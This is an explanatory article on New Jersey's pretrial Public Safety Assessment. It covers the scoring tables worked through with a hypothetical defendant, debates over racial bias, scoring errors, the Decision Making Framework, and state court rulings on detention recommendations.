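The statute's provisions on demographic data seem to conflict at first. One sentence says that the risk assessment instrument "shall gather demographic information" about the defendant, including race, ethnicity, gender, financial resources and socio-economic status. The next says that release recommendations "shall not be discriminatory" based on race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status. Both date from the original act, as New Jersey Revised Statutes (2014) confirms.

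A court can record a defendant's race without using it in the score, and someone has to record race to find out whether a score that ignores it is fair. Suppose police rearrest 35 percent of the defendants with a certain score. The rate could be 35 percent for both Black and white defendants, or 30 percent for one group and 40 percent for the other, and researchers can't tell which without knowing each defendant's race. They also need race data to tell whether a factor like the area in the invented county predicts arrest independently of race or only because it reveals race.

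Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) tells courts that use the PSA to measure disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic factors. Sacramento County Probation Department (2022) quotes a California law, SB 36, that goes further by requiring validations to measure both a tool's accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

Read literally, New Jersey's statute requires the instrument itself to gather the demographic data, but the PSA's only demographic input is age. The state gets race from its electronic complaint system instead. In its report for 2022 to 2024, New Jersey Courts used these records to show who received summonses and warrants. The system had recorded race from the start but only later added a separate indicator for Hispanic ethnicity. The courts warn that this change may explain some of the apparent shift in defendants from "other" to white.

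There is less public evidence that the state collects data on financial resources and socio-economic status. The same report breaks down complaints and jail counts by race but not by income. Morisy (2016), in *Open Public Records Act Request*, asked the courts for any records on how they were carrying out the demographic rule, but the request's public page shows reminders and no answer. Without income data, nobody can check whether recommendations discriminate against the poor, even though the reform was largely about them.

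The data on race are good enough for research. MDRC's *New Jersey Criminal Justice Reform Advancing Racial Equity (NJ CARE) Study* sets out a plan to use data on nearly 900,000 arrests from 2014 through 2017 to test whether the reform affected Black and white defendants differently.

The statute does not define "discriminatory." A court could take it to mean that two people with the same record and charges must get the same recommendation whatever their race. The PSA helps to satisfy that test because race is not an input, but the invented county's score, which used only people's addresses, would also satisfy it. Under one definition in the New York City article, a fair tool would not recommend release more often for white defendants than for others, and Hamilton's results suggest that recommendations based on the PSA could easily fail this test. A third definition requires a given score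 to mean the same chance of failure for every group. Mayson explains that some of these standards are mutually exclusive and that the law gives no useful guidance about which should come first.

The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) suggests three conditions for calling a tool unbiased. The formula must leave out race, the tool must predict similarly well for different groups, and its factors must not be so strongly correlated with race that they serve as proxies. The PSA meets the first by design, and researchers can test the second with enough data. The third requires a judgment about how strong a correlation is too strong, which can't be made from the data alone.

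### The dispute over criminal history

The main civil rights objection is that criminal records partly measure what the police do. In the invented county, 40 percent of released defendants in each area might commit a new offense. If police patrol A more heavily, they might catch three-quarters of the reoffenders there but only half of those in B. The rearrest rates would be 30 percent in A and 20 percent in B, as before, even though defendants in both areas reoffend at the same rate. A score built on these records would rate Black defendants as riskier on average. It would also pass a later accuracy test, because the police would still be catching a larger share of the reoffenders in A.

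Predicting equally well across racial groups is important, but validation studies of the PSA measure success by arrests and court records. If those records are skewed, the score can match them for every group and still misjudge who commits crimes. This weakens a common defense of the PSA. In Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters, opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020), Alison Shames, co-director of the organization that promotes the score, called it objective and said that validation studies showed it "predicts equally well for people across race and ethnicity."

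In July 2018, more than 100 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, signed a statement against pretrial algorithms, In These Times (2018) reported. They argued that the underlying data, such as arrest rates and earlier failures to appear, reflected systemic bias against people of color. NACDL's *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) described a "large and growing number" of advocates who opposed any use of these tools before trial. It added that the evidence did not clearly show that the tools produced lasting reductions in jailing.

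Some critics had once been supporters. In 2017 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, published a paper titled *Pretrial Risk Assessment Can Produce Race-Neutral Results*. By 2021 Hamilton was describing the group as a former advocate of risk assessment that had reversed course and explained that "there is no pretrial justice without racial justice." The ACLU of New Jersey, which helped write the state's bail law, now argues that people of color are likely to get higher scores because police arrest them more often and courts sentence them more harshly. It still considers the end of cash bail a success.

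Arnold Ventures, which owns the PSA, funded the study *Beyond the Algorithm*. Even so, co-author Matt Watkins conceded part of the point, saying that there was "no way to square the circle" by using data from a biased system to remove its bias, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Algorithms Used Appropriately Can Reduce Racial Disparities*.

Nobody knows how large the distortion is. Some scholars think it is small for serious violence, because the racial makeup of the people police arrest resembles that of the offenders victims report. Mayson replies that some communities may report certain crimes less often than others. She is more confident that there is distortion for minor offenses, where policing varies most, and argues that tools should stop predicting "any arrest." Her objection applies more strongly to the PSA's new criminal activity score, which counts minor charges as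 well as serious ones, than to its flag for violence, though violent crimes are rarer and so harder to predict.

Defenders reply that judges deciding without the score would be worse. APPR points out that the PSA uses the same information that judges normally consider. New Jersey judges already weighed criminal records under the old bail rules, but the rules set no fixed weight for a conviction, so two judges could treat the same record very differently. Hamilton cites a study in which both Black and white judges exaggerated the danger of releasing Black defendants. Alsdorf told Vice that this kind of human prediction had produced the existing racial disparities in detention.

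Mayson compares prediction to a mirror of the past, precise when an algorithm makes the prediction and cloudy when a judge relies on intuition. Rejecting the algorithm, she argues, leaves the inequality in place and makes it harder to see. Anyone can work out how many points the PSA gave a defendant for old convictions, which is impossible with a judge's hunch.

This is a good reply to anyone who would go back to the old system, but a consistent score does not guarantee consistent decisions. Mayson cites research from Kentucky, where judges in largely white rural counties responded to risk scores differently from judges in urban counties with more Black residents, and white defendants benefited more as a result. The PSA also does not necessarily replace the judge's own view of the record. A judge who sees a high score and then reads the convictions behind it may count the same history twice.

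The reply also does not address the 2018 statement's proposal to end money bail and sharply reduce pretrial detention without adopting a risk tool. A state that released nearly everyone would have much less need to rank defendants. New Jersey had instead chosen to detain some defendants without bail because they were dangerous, so someone had to decide which ones.

Mayson proposes keeping the predictions but offering high-risk defendants help, where possible, instead of jailing them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil made a similar suggestion to Vice about missed court dates. She suggested finding out why people have trouble getting to court and helping them get there. A biased prediction does less damage if it leads to a text message or a ride to the courthouse than if it leads to jail.

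## How points become a score

Anyone with a defendant's court record and the published tables can work out a PSA score by hand. Each of the nine risk factors adds a fixed number of points to one or more of three raw scores, and a second table converts the totals into the results a judge sees. Two of the results are scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear (FTA) and one for new criminal activity (NCA). The third is a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity (NVCA).

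The Laura and John Arnold Foundation published the points in 2016. The table gives them in New Jersey's terms, in which a disorderly persons offense is roughly a misdemeanor and an indictable offense is roughly a felony.

| Risk factor | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at current arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Violent current charge | – | – | 2 |
| Violent current charge and age 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
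| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior disorderly persons conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior indictable conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two | – | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: three or more | – | 2 | 2 |
| Missed hearings in past two years: one | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearings in past two years: two or more | 4 | 2 | – |
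| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence of 14 days or more | – | 2 | – |
| **Maximum** | **7** | **13** | **7** |

The foundation's version of May 2020 has the same points, and APPR still lists the same factors for each score. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation converts the raw scores as follows:

| Scaled score | Raw FTA | Raw NCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
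| 3 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 to 13 |

A raw NVCA score of 4 or more produces the flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires courts to report the three results separately and prohibits combining them into one total.

### One defendant, scored by hand

A hypothetical 22-year-old man is charged with third-degree theft, an indictable offense. He has another case pending and one disorderly persons conviction, and he missed one hearing last year.

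For the FTA score, he gets one point for the pending case, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing:

$$\text{Raw FTA} = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4$$

For the NCA score, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending case, one for the conviction and one for the missed hearing:

$$\text{Raw NCA} = 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7$$

Theft is not a violent charge, so his only NVCA points come from the pending case and the conviction:

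$$\text{Raw NVCA} = 1 + 1 = 2$$

The judge would see an FTA score of 4, an NCA score of 5 and no flag. Each row of the next table changes one fact about the defendant and keeps the others the same.

| Change | FTA (raw → scaled) | NCA (raw → scaled) | NVCA (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 2, no flag |
| He is 23 | 4 → 4 | 5 → 4 | 2, no flag |
| He once got a 14-day jail sentence | 4 → 4 | 9 → 6 | 2, no flag |
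| He has no pending case | 3 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 1, no flag |
| His conviction was for an indictable offense | 4 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 2, no flag |
| He missed the hearing 25 months ago | 3 → 4 | 6 → 4 | 2, no flag |
| The current charge is simple assault | 4 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 4, flag |

One step on the scale can change the recommendation. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends closer monitoring for a defendant like this one if his NCA score is 5 rather than 4, and recommends against release if it is 6.

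### What the arithmetic reveals

A pending charge adds three points to the NCA score and a felony conviction adds only one, even though the charge has not been proved. This weighting could still predict well, since a defendant with a pending case has allegedly already offended while on release, which is what the NCA score tries to predict. The comparison also understates the weight of serious convictions. A felony often brings a sentence of at least 14 days, which adds two more points, and a violent felony adds at least one more.

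The age rule gives two points to anyone 22 or younger and none to anyone older. Losing those points lowers the invented defendant's NCA score from 5 to 4 on his 23rd birthday, although a person's risk presumably declines gradually.

The assessment caps the points a criminal history can add. A defendant with ten felony convictions gets the same point as a defendant with one, and a 14-year sentence adds no more than a 14-day sentence. Tony Ribera, a former San Francisco police chief, objected to this in KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*, correctly noting that three violent offenses count the same as ten. Whether the cap makes the predictions worse depends on how much riskier a defendant with ten convictions is than one with three.

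The conversion table then limits the effect of a defendant's history again, because raw NCA scores of 9 and 13 both become a 6. By contrast, only a defendant with the maximum of 7 points reaches the top of the FTA scale. Getting all 7 points requires a pending case, a conviction, two recent missed hearings and an older one.

The current charge does not affect the FTA and NCA scores. A 40-year-old with a clean record gets a 1 on both scales whether the charge is shoplifting or murder. This is a large change from the old bail system, where the charge could dominate the decision. New Jersey does, however, consider the charge when it turns scores into recommendations.

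Even the violence flag depends heavily on a defendant's criminal history. The flag requires four points, and a violent charge alone adds two, or three if the defendant is 20 or younger. A 19-year-old with no record who is charged with murder does not get the flag. A defendant whose current charge is not violent gets it only with a pending case and at least three violent convictions.

### Close cases under New Jersey's definitions

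Adding up the points is easy, but the person or program doing it must first interpret the records. New Jersey Courts settled many of the borderline cases in its December 2018 definitions.

An offense counts as violent if a person causes or tries to cause physical injury to someone else through force. Attempts and conspiracies count the same as completed crimes. Threats and harassment don't count, except for stalking. Reckless or negligent conduct counts only if the charge is manslaughter or homicide.

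The courts also list the statutes that count as violent, and the list is broader than this definition. It includes recklessly injuring someone with a car, negligently injuring someone with a deadly weapon and pointing a gun at someone. Every crime on the list adds two points, whether it is murder or simple assault, which is usually a disorderly persons offense. This is why the invented defendant gets the flag when his charge changes from theft to simple assault. Past violent convictions count separately even if they all came from one incident, so a single fight with three victims can give a defendant the maximum for that factor.

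A charge is pending if it has a future court date, is waiting for a grand jury or has stalled because the defendant did not appear. New Jersey treats a case as pending until sentencing, even after a guilty plea, which can produce odd results. Someone who allegedly offends a week before sentencing gets three NCA points for the old case, while someone who allegedly offends a week after receiving probation gets only one point, for the conviction.

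A missed hearing does not count if records confirm that the defendant was in jail or prison at the time, even if the court issued a warrant. It also does not count if the court withdrew the notice or warrant the same day. The two-year window runs back from the date of the current arrest. A hearing missed 23 months before that date adds two FTA points and one NCA point, while one missed 25 months before adds one FTA point, which never expires, and no NCA points.

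For past incarceration, the 14 days must come from a single sentence, so two ten-day sentences do not qualify. A suspended sentence does not count either. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), which courts around the country can adapt, counts the length of the sentence, not the time served. A defendant sentenced to 20 days and released after ten for good behavior still gets the two points.

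New Jersey counts some offenses differently from the national manual. It ignores traffic offenses, while the manual counts those that can lead to jail. A person with one such conviction and no other record would get an NCA score of 2 under the manual and 1 in New Jersey. The state also ignores its own petty disorderly persons offenses but counts anything that another state calls a misdemeanor, so conduct in another state may add a point when similar conduct in New Jersey would not.

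The definitions also affect how missed hearings count. Under the manual, a defendant who misses hearings in two cases before the same judge at the same hour has two failures to appear, which add four FTA points. New Jersey counts a single court appearance once, whatever the number of charges, which suggests the same absence would add two points.

These differences are probably small for most defendants. But the manual tells courts to use the definitions the researchers used to create the PSA, because the predictions may be less accurate otherwise. New Jersey Courts maintain that their changes are consistent with the original research.

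The manual's own rules can also have strange effects. They use the defendant's age at the current arrest, even if that arrest is for missing court in an old case. Suppose a 22-year-old skips a hearing and police find him after he turns 23. He loses two NCA points for age and gains one for the missed hearing, so his raw NCA score falls by one. New Jersey avoids this by counting the original charge as pending, which adds three points.

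### The dispute over guns

Prosecutors and police objected to the definition of violence within months of the reform. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General (2017) wrote to the courts asking them to treat certain firearms offenses, and dangerous flight from police in a car, as violent. The letter described a man police found with a handgun loaded with hollow-point bullets. His FTA and NCA scores were both 1 and he had no flag, and the judge released him on his own recognizance. Those scores mean he had no points on either scale, so he was at least 23 and had no convictions, pending cases or missed hearings that counted.

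Another case in the letter shows how much can depend on a definition. A 21-year-old on parole for unlawful possession of a handgun faced a charge of robbery, in which the victim suffered a deep cut over the eye. His scores were FTA 2 and NCA 4, with no flag, and a reader can reproduce them:

- The handgun conviction gives him one FTA point, for a scaled score of 2.
- He gets two NCA points for his age, one for the conviction and two for the prison sentence, which makes five and a scaled score of 4.
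- Robbery gives him two NVCA points and the conviction adds one, which leaves him a point short of the flag.

He would have received the flag if he had been 20. He would also have received it if New Jersey counted handgun possession as violent, because his old conviction would then have added another point. His juvenile record, which the letter called extremely extensive, added no points.

The letter also said that the PSA gives too little weight to crimes committed on pretrial release, probation or parole. This is partly wrong, since a pending charge adds more NCA points than any other factor. But being on probation or parole adds no points itself, although the underlying conviction and sentence can.

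The letter's cases are a weak argument for changing the score, though they may be a good one for changing the recommendations. Prosecutors chose them because they were alarming, and the letter does not report whether any of the defendants hurt someone after release. A defendant can face a very serious charge without being especially likely to face a new violent charge in the next few months. To find out whether gun charges should add points, researchers would need to compare the later arrests of released defendants with and without gun charges.

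Lawmakers have tried to make the change by statute. According to BillTrack50's *NJ A4920* (2024), an October 2024 bill would have required the PSA to treat a wide range of firearms offenses, including threats with a gun, as violent. It died in committee in January 2026.

### Wrong records and misread rules

Since December 2023, police have received a preliminary PSA automatically once they fingerprint a suspect and request a complaint-warrant, according to New Jersey Courts' *Directive #22-23* (2023). Software adds the points correctly, but the score can still be wrong if the records are wrong. If a court had dismissed the invented defendant's other case and nobody had updated the database, his NCA score would be 5 when it should be 3.

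Under the national manual, staff usually resolve unclear records in the defendant's favor. If they cannot tell whether a charge in another state is still pending, they leave it out. They count a conviction as violent only if they can confirm that the offense was violent.

A well-documented error occurred in San Francisco, which also used the PSA. On July 11, 2017, a judge there released Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old facing a gun charge, on condition that he check in regularly. Five days later, Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, died in a robbery at the city's Twin Peaks lookout. Mims and a second defendant later received life without parole for the murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

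The mistake concerned the ninth risk factor, a prior sentence to incarceration. ABC7 News reported that Mims's assessment was marked "no," although he had served three months for violating probation. The PSA relies on records rather than interviews, though the station wrote as if Mims had answered the question himself. In KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the head of the nonprofit that prepared the scores said, more plausibly, that her staff had miscounted his days in jail. She promised to retrain them on "the various ways sentences to jail may appear on RAP sheets."

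KTVU reported that Mims had a score of six and should have had two more points. The six was probably his raw NCA score, because the scaled score stops at 6 and could not have risen by two. Two more raw points would have raised his scaled score from 4 to 5 and, under San Francisco's rules, changed the recommendation from release with conditions to no release. French's sister told ABC7 News that the nonprofit had admitted this in a letter to the judges.

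The judge might have released Mims anyway, so nobody can be sure that the error led to French's death. Other people also had a chance to catch it. The prosecutor told the court he had reviewed the assessment and that it appeared to take account of everything in his file. The error was one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and anyone who compared the form with the criminal record could have corrected it, although a Los Angeles prosecutor blamed "algorithms that no one really understands."

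It is unclear how common such errors are. A spokesman for San Francisco's district attorney told KPBS that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions," but he gave no number. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) recalculated the violence flag for 1,916 assessments from the city's pilot and matched the original form in 99.3 percent of cases. Staff were evidently applying the formula for the flag correctly, but the researchers took the criminal history on the forms as given, so their check could not catch a mistake like the one about Mims.

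The current charge can also mislead even when the scorer makes no mistake. Police choose the charge at booking, and the PSA uses it before a prosecutor has time to review the evidence. Lum and colleagues rescored the San Francisco defendants using only the charges that ended in conviction. The flag had appeared in about 20 percent of cases with the booking charges, and in 10.9 percent of cases it appeared only with those charges. This happened to 14.5 percent of Black defendants and 8.2 percent of the others.

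Some of those charges were well founded. Prosecutors drop some accurate charges in plea bargains, and the researchers did not count convictions from a defendant's other cases, even when one plea deal covered them all. But an officer who wants to keep someone in jail could choose a violent charge over a similar nonviolent one, adding two points to the NVCA score, or three if the suspect is 20 or younger. Under the national manual, staff should update the assessment if a prosecutor later changes the charge from violent to nonviolent, but by then the defendant may already have spent a night or two in jail.

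## From score to recommendation to judge

Police see a suspect's PSA before a judge does and use it to help decide whether the suspect goes home or to jail. If the suspect goes to jail, court staff check the score and apply the Decision Making Framework (DMF), a published set of rules, to produce a recommendation for the judge. New Jersey produced 54,633 PSAs in 2024.

### From fingerprints to the first appearance

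After an arrest, police scan the suspect's fingerprints and enter the alleged offenses. A court computer program finds the suspect's records in state databases and calculates a preliminary PSA. The officer then has to choose between a complaint-summons and a complaint-warrant.

Some charges, including murder, robbery, carjacking and sexual assault, always require police to apply for a warrant. For many others, whether they do depends partly on the PSA. Porrino (2017), in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive 2016-6 v3.0*, told police to seek a warrant if the FTA or NCA score is 3 or higher or there is a violence flag. A prosecutor, or a police supervisor with the county prosecutor's authority, can make an exception. A judge or another court official must then find probable cause and approve the warrant.

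The threshold was originally 4. Porrino (2017), in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive No. 2016-6 v2.0*, lowered it that May to match the DMF, under which a score of 3 could already lead to a recommendation for monitoring. Pretrial Services does not monitor people who receive a summons, so police who issued one at that score were ruling out supervision that the courts would have recommended. But the lower threshold is hard on defendants who score near it, because they may spend up to two days in jail so that a judge can order monitoring as light as one phone call a month.

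In domestic violence cases, police also use a second score, the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA). An officer answers 13 yes-or-no questions, partly by interviewing the victim. A score of 3 or more creates a presumption in favor of a warrant, whatever the PSA score, and at 5 or more prosecutors should normally seek detention. The courts declined to use the ODARA because they believed they needed the Legislature's permission. Porrino therefore barred police and prosecutors from giving judges the score, so a judge may have to rule on a detention request without seeing the score that led to it. Police and prosecutors should still pass on relevant facts they learned while preparing the score.

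If a prosecutor changes the charges before filing them, police should run the PSA again. If that isn't feasible, they must tell the official who reviews the warrant that the score was based on different offenses.

Once the defendant is in jail on a warrant, Pretrial Services staff review the preliminary PSA, correct it if necessary and prepare the recommendation. The courts aim to have the recommendation ready within 24 hours, before the judge's 48-hour deadline. The judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer all receive the final PSA at the first appearance, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's 2023 review of the reform, *Report of the Reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice*.

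A prosecutor who wants to keep a defendant in jail files a detention motion, and the defendant stays in jail until the hearing, which is usually held within days. Prosecutors can file a motion only if police obtained a warrant and the charge is an indictable offense or a disorderly persons offense involving domestic violence. In 2022 they filed motions against 14,973 defendants, 43.1 percent of those with warrants. Judges decided 12,301 of the motions and granted 6,966.

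### The twelve steps

The latest version of the DMF appears to be the one New Jersey Courts issued in November 2024. Pretrial Services follows the DMF's twelve steps in order, and an early step can determine the recommendation regardless of the scores.

| Step | What staff check | Result if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The PSA results | Staff continue to Step 2 |
| 2 | A charge of murder or a crime that carries a possible life sentence | No release |
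| 3 | Certain gun charges, such as having a machine gun or sawed-off shotgun | No release |
| 4 | A listed crime, such as burglary or aggravated assault, together with a gun charge | No release |
| 5 | An FTA or NCA score of 6 | No release, subject to Step 12 |
| 6 | A violence flag and a violent current charge | No release, subject to Step 12 |
| 7 | Other listed charges, such as sexual assault, carjacking or first-degree robbery | No release |
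| 8 | Two earlier arrests, with both sets of charges still pending at the time of the new offense | No release, subject to Step 12 |
| 9 | The FTA and NCA scores together, in a matrix | A level of release |
| 10 | A remaining charge under the No Early Release Act, which restricts parole | One level stricter |
| 11 | Certain other weapons charges, such as carrying a handgun without a permit | One level stricter |
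| 12 | Whether the law allows detention for the most serious charge | If not, PML 3 at most |

Only Steps 5, 6 and 9 use the PSA results to choose a recommendation. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 7 recommend against release because of the charges alone, so anyone can predict the recommendation for a carjacking suspect without calculating a score. Step 8 depends on a detail of the defendant's record that the PSA does not count.

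Defendants who reach the matrix get a recommendation for release on their own recognizance or at a pretrial monitoring level (PML). PML 1 requires one phone call a month, and PML 2 adds a monthly meeting. PML 3 requires a call and a meeting every other week. The strictest level adds home detention or electronic monitoring. Everyone released, even on recognizance, gets automatic court date reminders, and staff keep checking for new arrests.

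This is the middle of the matrix:

| | NCA 2 | NCA 3 | NCA 4 | NCA 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FTA 3 or 4** | PML 1 | PML 1 | PML 2 | PML 3 |
| **FTA 5** | PML 2 | PML 2 | PML 3 | PML 3 with home detention or electronic monitoring |

The NCA score affects the matrix's recommendation more than the FTA score does. At an NCA score of 3, 4 or 5, a defendant gets the same recommendation whether the FTA score is 2, 3 or 4. The matrix also combines the two risks, which the PSA scores separately, into a single level of supervision. A defendant with FTA 5 and NCA 3 gets PML 2, and so does one with FTA 3 and NCA 4. The judge can still look at the two scores and order conditions that better fit the defendant's risks.

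### The invented defendant's recommendation

The 22-year-old from the previous section, charged with third-degree theft, has an FTA score of 4, an NCA score of 5 and no flag. None of Steps 2 to 8 applies to him. The matrix gives PML 3, and Steps 10 to 12 leave it unchanged. Each row below changes one fact about him.

| Change | FTA and NCA | Deciding step | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 5 | 9 | PML 3 |
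| He is 23 | 4 and 4 | 9 | PML 2 |
| He has no pending case | 4 and 3 | 9 | PML 1 |
| He once got a 14-day jail sentence | 4 and 6 | 5 | No Release Recommended |
| He has pending charges from two earlier arrests | 4 and 5 | 8 | No Release Recommended |
| He also faces a charge of carrying a handgun without a permit | 4 and 5 | 11 | PML 3 with home detention or electronic monitoring |
| The charge is simple assault instead of theft | 4 and 5, with a flag | 6, then 12 | PML 3 |

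The last row shows why Step 12 is necessary. The flag and the violent charge lead to a recommendation against release, but simple assault is usually a disorderly persons offense, and a judge cannot order detention for one unless it involves domestic violence. Step 12 therefore lowers the recommendation to PML 3. If the alleged victim were his girlfriend, the recommendation against release would remain.

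The handgun charge affects the recommendation much more when combined with some other charges. If police had charged him with burglary instead of theft, the gun would have triggered Step 4, and Pretrial Services would have recommended against release regardless of his scores.

The prosecutor may ask for detention even when Pretrial Services recommends release. In the May 2017 directive, Porrino told prosecutors to presume that they should seek detention for a third- or fourth-degree crime if the NCA score is 5, and for any indictable crime allegedly committed on pretrial release. Both presumptions apply to the invented defendant. Unless the prosecutor found reasons to make an exception, the defendant would face a detention motion, even though the courts' own rules suggest release with a phone call and a meeting every other week.

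### Recommendations that ignore the score

The first version of the DMF was confusing about the highest-risk defendants. The report read "Release Not Recommended" and then listed conditions to impose "If Released." On March 2, 2017, the courts' acting administrative director removed the conditions, explaining that the old wording had always meant that detention was preferred and that the conditions were for judges who disagreed.

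Later that month, an appeals court ruled in *State of New Jersey vs. C.W* (Sabatino, 2017), a case that had used the old wording. Prosecutors had accused C.W., a 20-year-old, of attempting to sexually assault an 11-year-old girl who lived nearby. His FTA score was 1 and his NCA score was 2, with the NCA score due entirely to his age. He had no adult record. As a juvenile, he had been found responsible for an attempted sexual assault, had violated probation twice and had received three years of confinement, but the PSA counted none of this.

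Pretrial Services recommended against release, almost certainly because of the charge, but its one-page report gave no reason. The defense argued that some charges produced this recommendation automatically. At the appeal hearing, neither the local prosecutor nor the deputy attorney general knew whether that was true.

The trial judge had released C.W., apparently influenced by the low scores, without giving the specific explanation the law requires for rejecting a recommendation. The appeals court sent the case back for another decision. It held that a recommendation against release does not create a presumption the defendant has to overcome. Under the court rules of the time, a judge could still treat it as prima facie evidence, meaning evidence enough to justify detention if nothing outweighs it. The court added that judges may consider a juvenile record and sometimes give it great weight.

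Prosecutors wanted more charges to lead to automatic recommendations against release. In an April 2017 letter, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General asked the courts to count certain gun crimes as violent and to make these recommendations for those crimes, for dangerous flight from police, and for offenses committed on pretrial release, probation or parole. The letter described a man who was on release for alleged drug crimes when police charged him with burglary, about two weeks after the alleged drug crimes. He scored FTA 3 and NCA 5. Pretrial Services recommended weekly reporting, but the judge required only a phone call every other week.

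The letter's gun cases are less persuasive. It described three defendants whom judges had released as Pretrial Services recommended, but prosecutors had not asked for detention for any of them. The prosecutors blamed the "significant practical obstacles" that low scores and recommendations for release had created. Those obstacles may have been real, but the cases do not show that judges would have refused to detain the defendants if asked.

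The courts granted part of the request. In 2017 the state Supreme Court added what is now Step 8, and by May 2018 seven weapons offenses led to automatic recommendations against release. Dangerous flight from police is still not on the list, although Porrino told prosecutors to presume they should seek detention for it.

### The Travis ruling and the 2022 gun law

The growing list of charges raised a legal problem because the Legislature had created a presumption of detention only for murder and crimes that carry a possible life sentence. The New Jersey Judiciary's *State v. Hassan Travis* concerned whether automatic recommendations against release improperly expanded that category.

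Travis, who was 23, faced charges of robbing a man of $25 and shooting at him. He had no convictions, pending cases or missed hearings, and both his scores were 1. Pretrial Services recommended against release because of the robbery charge. The judge ordered detention, citing the recommendation as well as the violence of the crime, fingerprint evidence, the victim's identification and Travis's motive to flee.

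Travis then pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge, but the Supreme Court decided the legal question anyway. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, which covered two appeals, Rabner (2018) wrote that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the law presumes detention for that charge. The court also removed the rule that let judges treat recommendations as prima facie evidence.

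The New Jersey Judiciary (2018) then explained how people already in detention could ask for a new hearing. They qualified only if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation of this kind. The order in Travis's case would not have met that test because it gave several other reasons.

The ruling limited the effect of charge-based recommendations but left them in place. Justice Barry Albin agreed with the decision but hoped the court would soon address the "seeming incongruity" between the law and the DMF. Pretrial Services still recommends against release for first-degree robbery, whatever the defendant's scores.

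There is a reasonable case for considering the charge separately, because the PSA estimates the chance of a new arrest but not how much harm the new crime would do. A small chance of another shooting may matter more than a large chance of another theft. According to slides quoted in *C.W.*, the PSA's developers advised recommending detention for charges where it would usually be "appropriate regardless of the risk assessment results." But a recommendation based on the charge is a policy judgment, and a judge who sees it next to two risk scores could mistake it for a prediction. Even the Supreme Court attributed the recommendation against Travis to the PSA, although the PSA had given him the lowest possible scores.

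In June 2022 the Legislature partly reversed the ruling for gun crimes. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, told judges that Pretrial Services must now recommend against release for certain offenses under the Graves Act, which requires prison terms for many gun crimes. If a judge finds probable cause for such an offense, the recommendation may again serve as prima facie evidence. No other recommendation against release has this status. The law did not create a presumption of detention or change the prosecutor's burden of proof.

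The courts added Steps 3 and 4 to carry out the law. The Legislature exempted some gun charges, including carrying a handgun without a permit, so that charge makes the invented defendant's recommendation only one level stricter. Travis would fare worse today than he would have after the 2018 ruling, because his robbery and gun charges together would trigger Step 4, and the recommendation could again be enough to support detention.

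Early data suggest that the law had a modest effect. The New Jersey Judiciary reported that judges detained 66.8 percent of defendants with the affected gun charges, slightly more than before. The November 2024 version of the DMF added home invasion burglary to Step 7, so that charge leads to a recommendation against release even when no gun is involved.

### How each side can challenge a recommendation

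Before arguing about detention, both sides can see the PSA and the defendant's court history, out-of-state charges, juvenile records and domestic violence restraining orders.

The defense can begin by checking the score. Jonathan Mercedes, the other defendant in the 2018 decision, faced charges over a road-rage shooting and, a few weeks later, over heroin that police found in his car. For the shooting, his FTA and NCA scores were both 4, and he had a violence flag. For the drug case, his FTA score rose to 5 and his NCA score to 6 because Pretrial Services counted the shooting charges as pending. The trial judge decided that those charges did not meet the definition of a pending charge, and the Supreme Court agreed. Without them, both scores in the drug case would also have been 4. Under today's matrix, two scores of 4 lead to PML 2, while an NCA score of 6 leads to a recommendation against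 release.

The court was less satisfied with other parts of the judge's reasoning. The judge had treated two drug convictions as one because Mercedes was sentenced for both on the same day, and had given little weight to his nine missed hearings. Eight of these were between three and a half and seven years old and together added only one point to his raw FTA score, but Rabner saw a "troublesome pattern" in them. A judge may therefore give a fact more weight than the PSA does, which can hurt or help the defendant.

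Prosecutors can add facts that the PSA leaves out, such as the strength of the evidence, how the crime was committed, threats against a witness, or gang membership. Porrino told police and prosecutors to inform the court when such facts suggest a defendant is more dangerous than the score indicates. He gave no similar instruction about facts that suggest less danger, so the defense has to find and present those.

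Many of them concern the personal ties that judges considered under the old bail rules. In a 2017 appeal published by the New Jersey Judiciary, Pretrial Services had recommended against releasing a man with five indictable convictions and five missed hearings. His lawyer asked for release with the strictest monitoring, saying the man had lived in the county all his life, had a job and saw his six-month-old child every day. The judge treated the recommendation as prima facie evidence for detention. Today a judge could do that only if the man faced one of the gun charges in the 2022 law, but could still consider the recommendation along with everything else.

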